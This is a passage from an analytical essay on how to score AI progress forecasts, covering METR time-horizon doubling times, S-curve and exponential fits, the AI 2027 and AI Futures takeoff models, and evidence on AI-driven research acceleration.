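| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 2.9 hours | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | by November 2026 | 3.5 hours | 7.7 hours | about 40 hours |

METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 is not quite an out-of-sample test, because METR published it in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date. The estimate's confidence interval also extended down to 1.8 hours, well below the S-curve's ceiling.

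Opus 4.6 is a better test, since METR's estimate came out eleven days after the paper. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the estimate's interval as 5 to 66 hours. METR measured Opus 4.6 on version 1.1 of its tasks, while Ge and colleagues had used version 1.0. Judging by the systems METR measured on both versions, the model's 12 hours on version 1.1 would be about seven or eight on version 1.0. That is still twice the ceiling, and by November 2026 the S-curve was too low by a factor of about eleven.

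Yet the S-curve predicted the first two systems better than the exponential did. It had followed the fast growth of 2025, while the exponential, pulled down by data going back to 2019, started too low and stayed below the S-curve until about March 2026. A test on only those two releases would have ranked the S-curve higher, although it was about to level off.

The S-curve was also very sensitive to new data. Adding Opus 4.5 to the fit moved the inflection point past the last system, and the resulting curve was almost indistinguishable from an exponential. METR cites this sensitivity as a reason not to use S-curves. The left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so if the data cover only that side, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

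The second model's projections stayed close to METR's for longer, until about July 2026. It used an S-curve for each component and put the inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. The reasoning component can at most double after its inflection point, which implies a ceiling of roughly ten hours for the whole model, a quarter of the November 2026 figure.

These failures rule out two particular S-curves, but not the possibility that growth will eventually level off. The warning about fragility was partly right, since the exponential in the table also ended up too low by a factor of five, but Ge and colleagues had suggested that it would be too high.

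### METR's seven-month doubling time

In its original report of March 2025, METR forecast that time horizons would keep growing exponentially and would double about every seven months. On that basis, it predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month.

METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from seven months to 131 days, a little over four months, in January 2026. The new figure covers systems since 2023 and uses a changed set of tasks, so the drop is not simply a correction. The table separates the effects of changing the period and changing the tasks, using METR's doubling times in days. The first row of the version 1.1 column keeps the old estimates for the three earliest systems.

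| Systems included | Version 1.0 tasks | Version 1.1 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Dropping the systems from before 2023 shortens the doubling time from 196 days to 165 on the same tasks. With the new tasks, it falls further to 131 days.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined that break by regressing the logarithm of the new horizon on the logarithm of the old for seven systems that METR had measured on both versions. A slope of 1 would mean that every horizon had changed by the same proportion, leaving the doubling time unchanged. The estimated slope was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so one doubling on the old scale corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one.

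Dividing the old doubling times by the slope of 1.206 turns 165 days into 137 and 109 days into 90, close to METR's new figures of 131 and 89. The change of tasks accounts for nearly all of the difference within each of those rows. The two calculations share many of the same estimates, so their agreement is not independent evidence, but it does show that changing the tasks can make progress look faster even when no new AI systems are added. The slope is uncertain, ranging from 1.13 to 1.28 when Costa leaves out one system at a time, and detecting a stretch of only 10% with reasonable power would take about 31 common systems.

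A fair test of the rate has to use version 1.0 throughout and include only systems released after the forecast. The original report also mentioned a possible faster trend since 2024, which *METR Time Horizons* gives as a doubling every three to five months, so METR had published two rates before the new systems came out. The next table applies both rates starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and had a horizon of 56 minutes.

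| System | Release | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 66 min | 75 min | 94 min |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 87 min | 121 min | 109 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 95 min | 142 min | 138 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 134 min | 257 min | 173 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 136 min | 265 min | 289 min |

All five systems exceeded the seven-month forecast. The four-month forecast has a typical error of 0.3 doublings, half that of the seven-month forecast. The five comparisons are weaker evidence than five independent ones would be, because they share a starting point. If METR had underestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by chance, all five later systems would seem to have improved faster than they did. Results for single systems are also noisy. The systems in the last two rows are five days apart, yet one horizon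 is two-thirds longer than the other.

Waiting helps more here than it would with a stable economic series, because the forecasts diverge over time. Forecasts with doubling times of seven and four months differ by 0.6 doublings after six months, hardly more than the noise in one system, and by 2.25 after 21 months. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to November 2026, the seven-month rate gives 7.5 hours and the four-month rate gives about 36. The reported figure was about a work week, and Faisal also reports a current doubling time of 3.6 months. METR was right about the direction, but its headline rate was much too slow. The faster rate, based on six data points, was about right.

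The prediction about month-long tasks has not yet been resolved. At the recent growth rate, it would come true in 2027, well within the predicted five years, so a forecast can come true even when the growth rate behind it was wrong.

*METR Time Horizons* later made a forecast that could instead prove too low. Its best guess in early 2026 was that growth would slow during the year and return to doubling every seven months in 2027, as developers ran out of cheap ways to expand reinforcement learning. No slowdown had appeared by November.

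### Benmark scores, revenue and mathematics

Time horizons are one series from one organization. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider set of forecasts over 18 months and concluded that superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) and the public had underestimated AI the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

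Todd's own forecasts are the easiest to check, because Todd entered them in a forecasting panel in August 2025. Todd expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For time horizons at an 80% success rate, most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026, which AI reached in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which still looked on track in October. Three of Todd's five forecasts were within the stated range, and two were far too low.

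Todd attributes the misses to an uncertainty that the backtests could not have resolved. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable hedge at the time, but it made the accuracy of many forecasts depend on the same unknown. Many forecasts that all missed low therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent misses would.

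The size of the miss also depends on which forecasters are counted, and "almost everyone" is too broad a description of who missed on the benchmarks. In a separate survey that Epoch AI scored, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also about right on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but 20 percentage points too low on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. Those respondents expected progress by the end of 2025 that Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the later panel, did not expect even by the end of 2026.

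Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd says AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

### When the measure runs out

Forecasts about AI systems become harder to score as the systems improve. METR needs tasks a system fails as well as tasks it solves, and its February 2026 progress report (METR, 2026) described even the expanded version 1.1 of the task suite as nearly saturated. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* noted that 12 hours, then the longest horizon, was close to the most METR could measure. The interval for Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, covers 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the four-month rate.

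On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its plot, along with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. It then added no models to the plot for six months, and listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as having no estimate. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on its abilities. With the help of a little extra information from Anthropic, METR judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, but a forecaster can't calculate an error from that judgement.

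The gap delayed a test of the S-curve dispute. The second model from Ge and colleagues would diverge from METR's exponential in July 2026, two months after the last point on the plot. Nobody could score the two on METR's measure until November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new evaluations, and by then METR had changed the tasks again.

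The new tasks make forecasts of a particular horizon harder to score than forecasts of a growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large could decide whether a forecast of "24 hours by December" came true, but it could not explain why an S-curve was too low by a factor of eleven. ErnestScribbler also points out that the doubling time itself could be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because their times would understate how difficult those tasks are. The available data can't test for this bias.

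Using several forecasts or analyses doesn't remove these problems if they all rely on the same measurements. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, 52 came from METR's time-horizon program, and none of the 35 open-weight systems (those anyone can download) had a METR horizon. Costa recommends that forecasters specify in advance the benchmark version, the method for converting between versions and the scoring rule. Someone forecasting time horizons for 2027 would therefore state which set of tasks will be used to judge the forecast and what happens if METR replaces that set first.

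## Comparing complex takeoff models

Extending METR's trend requires choosing a curve and estimating two or three coefficients. A takeoff model must also describe how AI speeds up AI research, which requires numbers that nobody has measured well, such as how much more a lab would achieve if it added researchers but no computing power for their experiments.

Neither full-sample criteria nor backtests can compare these models directly. Forecasters choose many of the parameters by judgment, so a penalty for estimated coefficients misses most of the complexity. Rival models are often not nested, because each uses equations the other lacks. There are no past takeoffs to hold out for a test.

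### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The group published it with a model of when a leading company would have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* describes two versions of the model. One extends METR's time-horizon trend. The other starts from a forecast for the research benchmark RE-Bench and adds the time needed to close the gaps between the benchmark and real work.

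The time-horizon version has four main inputs: the current horizon, its doubling time, the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and the effect of AI on the pace of research. It uses the horizon at an 80% success rate, which was 15 minutes at the start. The central doubling time was 4.5 months, close to METR's later estimate of 131 days for the 50% horizon. The forecasters disagreed widely about the horizon a superhuman coder would need, with one choosing 1.5 months of work and another 10 years.

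They also had to decide whether doublings get easier. They gave a 45% weight to growth that is faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then *n* doublings take

$$T\,(1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}) = T\,\frac{1 - 0.9^n}{0.1}$$

This total cannot exceed 10*T*, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. The table shows the time to reach each threshold without accounting for faster research. It counts a month of work as 167 hours and a year as 2,000 hours.

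| Growth | 1.5 months of work | 10 years of work | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 3.7 years | 6.1 years | Never |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 2.4 years | 3.1 years | 3.75 years |

The disagreement over the threshold changes the date by 2.4 years if growth is exponential, but by only about eight months if growth accelerates. The assumption about doublings therefore matters more than the threshold.

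METR's data could not have settled that assumption. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, making each doubling 10% shorter than the last raises the growth rate by about 0.75 doublings a year, each year. An estimate of this change based on frontier systems since 2023 has a standard error of about 0.46. The original version nevertheless fixed the shortening at 10% in every accelerating simulation.

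### The AI Futures model

In December 2025, the group released a replacement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. In the first, AI becomes what the group calls an *automated coder*, able to do all of a company's coding. In the second, AI's *research taste*, its ability to choose good research directions and experiments, improves until it matches that of the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without needing human researchers. In some simulations, superintelligence follows within months, while in others the acceleration fades until more computing power is available.

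The first stage uses time horizons to help estimate how much *effective compute* an automated coder would require. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The forecasters guess what time horizon the coder needs, then extend METR's trend to find how much effective compute it would take to reach that horizon. The rest of the model simulates how fast effective compute grows as companies add hardware and staff and as AI takes over more of the research.

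With median parameters, the new model put a superhuman coder in 2032, while the old one put it in 2027 or 2028. Thomas Kwa showed in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that the date depends heavily on the assumption about doublings. Changing only the parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling becomes could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures group says that only some of its parameter values have an empirical basis and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

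Kwa counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures model and built an alternative with eight. The alternative doesn't use time horizons, and its median date for automating 99% of AI research is in 2032, similar to the AI Futures model's date. The similar dates don't necessarily support either model, because Kwa took the parameter values partly from other timelines models and described them as educated guesses, so the two models could agree because they share the same wrong guesses.

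### Many curves through one history

A physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 model in June 2025. One of its main points was that many different curves fit the past time-horizon data but predict very different futures. A good fit to the past therefore gives little reason to believe the curve that AI 2027 uses.

The group agreed with this point and said it could have published the passage on its own blog, but it disagreed about what to do next. It argued that forecasters who reject an imperfect model still have to rely on something, usually intuition, and that a model at least makes their reasoning visible. The group tries to include the factors it considers most important. Simply extending METR's trend leaves out a future slowdown in computing power and the effect of AI on research, either of which could change the trend.

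It also defended accelerating growth. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition. It can reach that horizon after a finite amount of progress only if doublings eventually get faster. The group now thinks its 45% weight was too low. But this argument doesn't show when the acceleration starts, or that each doubling should take 10% less time rather than 2%.

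Leaving a factor out is also a judgment, because it sets the factor's effect to zero. But a guessed effect improves a forecast only if it is closer to the truth than zero is, so a modeller can be right that a factor matters and still make the forecast worse by including it. This is much like the break-even rule for an estimated coefficient, except that a guess has no standard error to compare with the effect.

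Complexity also creates room for mistakes. Correcting problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and making a few smaller changes moved one forecaster's median for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. Fixing a single bug in the code accounted for nine months of that shift. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

### Penalties, priors and backcasts

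AIC and BIC are of little help in choosing between the models. With 15 observations, BIC's penalty would be 89 points for 33 estimated parameters and 22 points for eight. If the forecasters set all the values by hand, the penalty is zero for both models. None of these figures measures how much freedom the forecasters had in choosing the equations and numbers.

The marginal likelihood can account for some of this freedom. The AI Futures model already draws its parameters from probability distributions, so an analyst could run the model with many sets of sampled values and average the probability that each set gives to the observed data. A parameter that lets the model predict almost anything would lower the average. But the result would depend on the distributions, which the forecasters also chose by judgment.

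Suppose the estimated yearly change in the growth rate is 0.7 doublings, with a standard error of 0.46. One model fixes the change at zero. A second model allows a change, with a normal prior of mean zero and standard deviation 3. The marginal likelihood favours the first model by about 2 to 1. If the second model's prior instead has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the marginal likelihood favours the second model by about 3 to 1. Someone who has already seen METR's plot could easily choose this narrower prior without meaning to cheat.

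Forecasters can pass a backtest by adjusting a model until it reproduces a history they already know. The AI 2027 group had not checked its model against the past before publishing it, and titotal showed that the match was poor. This was largely due to a bug. After the group fixed it, the accelerating version of the model matched past time horizons much better, but the exponential version matched them worse. The group attributed the improvement to luck, since nobody had aimed for it.

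That makes the match slightly better evidence than one the group had tuned for, though METR's series was already public when the group chose the curves. Running the model on the past also exposed an error in the code, a benefit of backtests that doesn't depend on statistical power.

Even an honest backtest would reveal little about the most important part of a takeoff model, its treatment of automation. Kwa wanted to backtest the simpler model on data from before 2026 but concluded that this was probably not feasible, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. Two models with opposite assumptions about automation could fit that data equally well.

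### Scoring forecasts that have dates

Diebold's distinction between comparing models and comparing forecasts is more useful here. Anyone can score a forecast with a date, whether it came from a one-parameter model, a 33-parameter model or intuition.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, did this for the group's own scenario. They estimated that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%. The 2025 figure depended on how they combined the predictions. Averaging over categories gave 58–66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They graded their own work, but the predictions had been public since April 2025, so they could not adjust the predictions to fit the outcomes.

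A simple example shows how much one new result can reveal. Suppose models A and B match past time horizons equally well. For a date next year, A's central forecast is 16 hours and B's is 64 hours, which is two doublings higher. Each forecast is normal on the scale of doublings, with a standard deviation of one. If the horizon turns out to be 64 hours, the ratio of the probabilities that B and A gave to this result is

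$$\frac{e^{-0^2/2}}{e^{-2^2/2}} = e^2 \approx 7.4$$

An analyst who began with even odds should now favour B by about 7 to 1. A result of 32 hours, halfway between the forecasts, would leave the odds unchanged. Even if B is right, the result has a 16% chance of falling on A's side of the midpoint.

Measurement error weakens this evidence. If the interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is a 95% interval, it implies a standard deviation of just under one doubling. Adding that much uncertainty to both forecasts reduces the odds from 7:1 to about 3:1. Measuring more systems from the same month would reduce the measurement error, but not the uncertainty about the trend, which affects all of those systems.

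The two growth curves in the AI 2027 model differ by about 0.3 doublings after one year and about 1.9 after two, so testing them after one year would have revealed almost nothing about which was more accurate.

A fair score also has to use the version of a forecast that existed before the result, even when the forecasters have sensibly revised it since. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), for example, moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Some of the change came from new data, but Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. If the horizon doubles every four months, that cut alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

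By August 2026 the group saw "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other measurable quantities, revenue and the speed-up AI gives software engineers.

Forecasters need more quantities of this kind, which they can observe before a takeoff and for which their models give different predictions. The table lists some candidates.

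| Quantity | Disagreement it could help to settle |
|---|---|
| Time horizon on a named date and set of tasks | Whether doublings get faster |
| Growth in effective compute | Whether software is improving faster than before |
| The part of any speed-up that AI caused | How much AI already contributes to research |
| Progress when research labour grows faster than computing power | Whether a shortage of computing power will limit a takeoff |

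METR published two analyses in November 2026 that bear on these quantities.

### The faster fall in pretraining loss

*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before developers train it further with reinforcement learning. Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's figures for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to these figures, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

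This matters for takeoff models because loss may track effective compute more closely than time horizons do. Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A takeoff model in which OpenAI's pretraining improved at a steady rate through 2026 now looks wrong, unless the bend comes from how OpenAI measured loss. The philosopher Toby Ord raised that possibility, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). The post calls it unlikely but notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text.

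gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the bend by arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research at once and caught up on computing power. If so, the fast improvement should slow once OpenAI has caught up. If instead AI is doing more of the research and a feedback loop has begun, the fast improvement should continue. Both explanations predict much the same data for the nine months since the bend, so this analysis cannot yet distinguish them.

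Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while time horizons grew rapidly. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports the opposite mismatch in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke its trend but the ECI did not, and says that METR has only a tentative explanation. A takeoff model that forecasts loss correctly may therefore still be wrong about capabilities, and vice versa.

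### Research acceleration at Anthropic

The other analysis, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines the feedback loop more directly. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

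The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also matched the data well. Outsiders can't check much further, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

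AI's contribution to the acceleration is even harder to establish. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, points out that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and that Anthropic had no similar speedup until late 2025. Anthropic may have gained the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later, in which case progress at OpenAI need not speed up again. If AI agents instead caused Anthropic's speedup, other companies with good agents should also speed up. The next year of data from several companies could help to distinguish these explanations.

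Computing power offers another explanation. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports. But companies also use computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

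With research compute fixed, research labour has to grow 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress. If both inputs double, progress also doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. AI's share is smaller because some of that labour is human. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand research compute as AI made its researchers more productive, which would put AI's share below half.

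Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees the METR report as evidence against an extreme view of bottlenecks, in which extra research labour hardly helps unless computing power also grows faster. Davidson finds a milder limit more plausible, in which computing power caps progress at several times today's pace, but a twofold acceleration is too small to test it. If research compute grew along with labour, as Tadepalli suggests, the report is weak evidence even against the extreme view.

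METR's estimate was also unlikely under the AI Futures model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that the estimate implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November 2026.

Suppose a rival model had given an acceleration that large a 20% chance. If the acceleration really was that large, the result favours the rival over the AI Futures model by at least 5 to 1. But suppose a report like METR's had a 90% chance of appearing if the acceleration was that large and a 30% chance if it was smaller. The AI Futures model would then have given the report a probability of about 32%, and the rival 42%, so the report favours the rival by only 1.3 to 1. Doubt about the cause of the acceleration therefore makes the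 report much weaker evidence for one model over the other.

Kwa's simpler model would not clearly have done better. In that model, research output depends on human labour *L*, computing power *C* and the share of tasks *f* that AI automates:

$$R = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}$$

Even at 0.35, the highest value Kwa allows for α, AI has to automate 78% of research tasks to raise output 1.7-fold, and Kwa assumed only 25–50% for January 2026. So a large acceleration due to AI would count against both models, without necessarily favouring either.

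Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold acceleration in November. The median date for an AI that can replace a company's human researchers became February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold acceleration in May moved the median later. Filtering is a legitimate way to update a model on new data, but the remaining simulations were chosen because they match the acceleration, so the match is not evidence for the model. They also come from a small tail of the original distribution, where an error in the model's structure would matter most. The group looked for such errors and reached no firm conclusion.

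All the forecasters in the group now expect such an AI in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. The forecast therefore couldn't be scored if there were a pause. Even without one, outsiders may struggle to judge the result, because the group defines the milestone roughly as when a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI.
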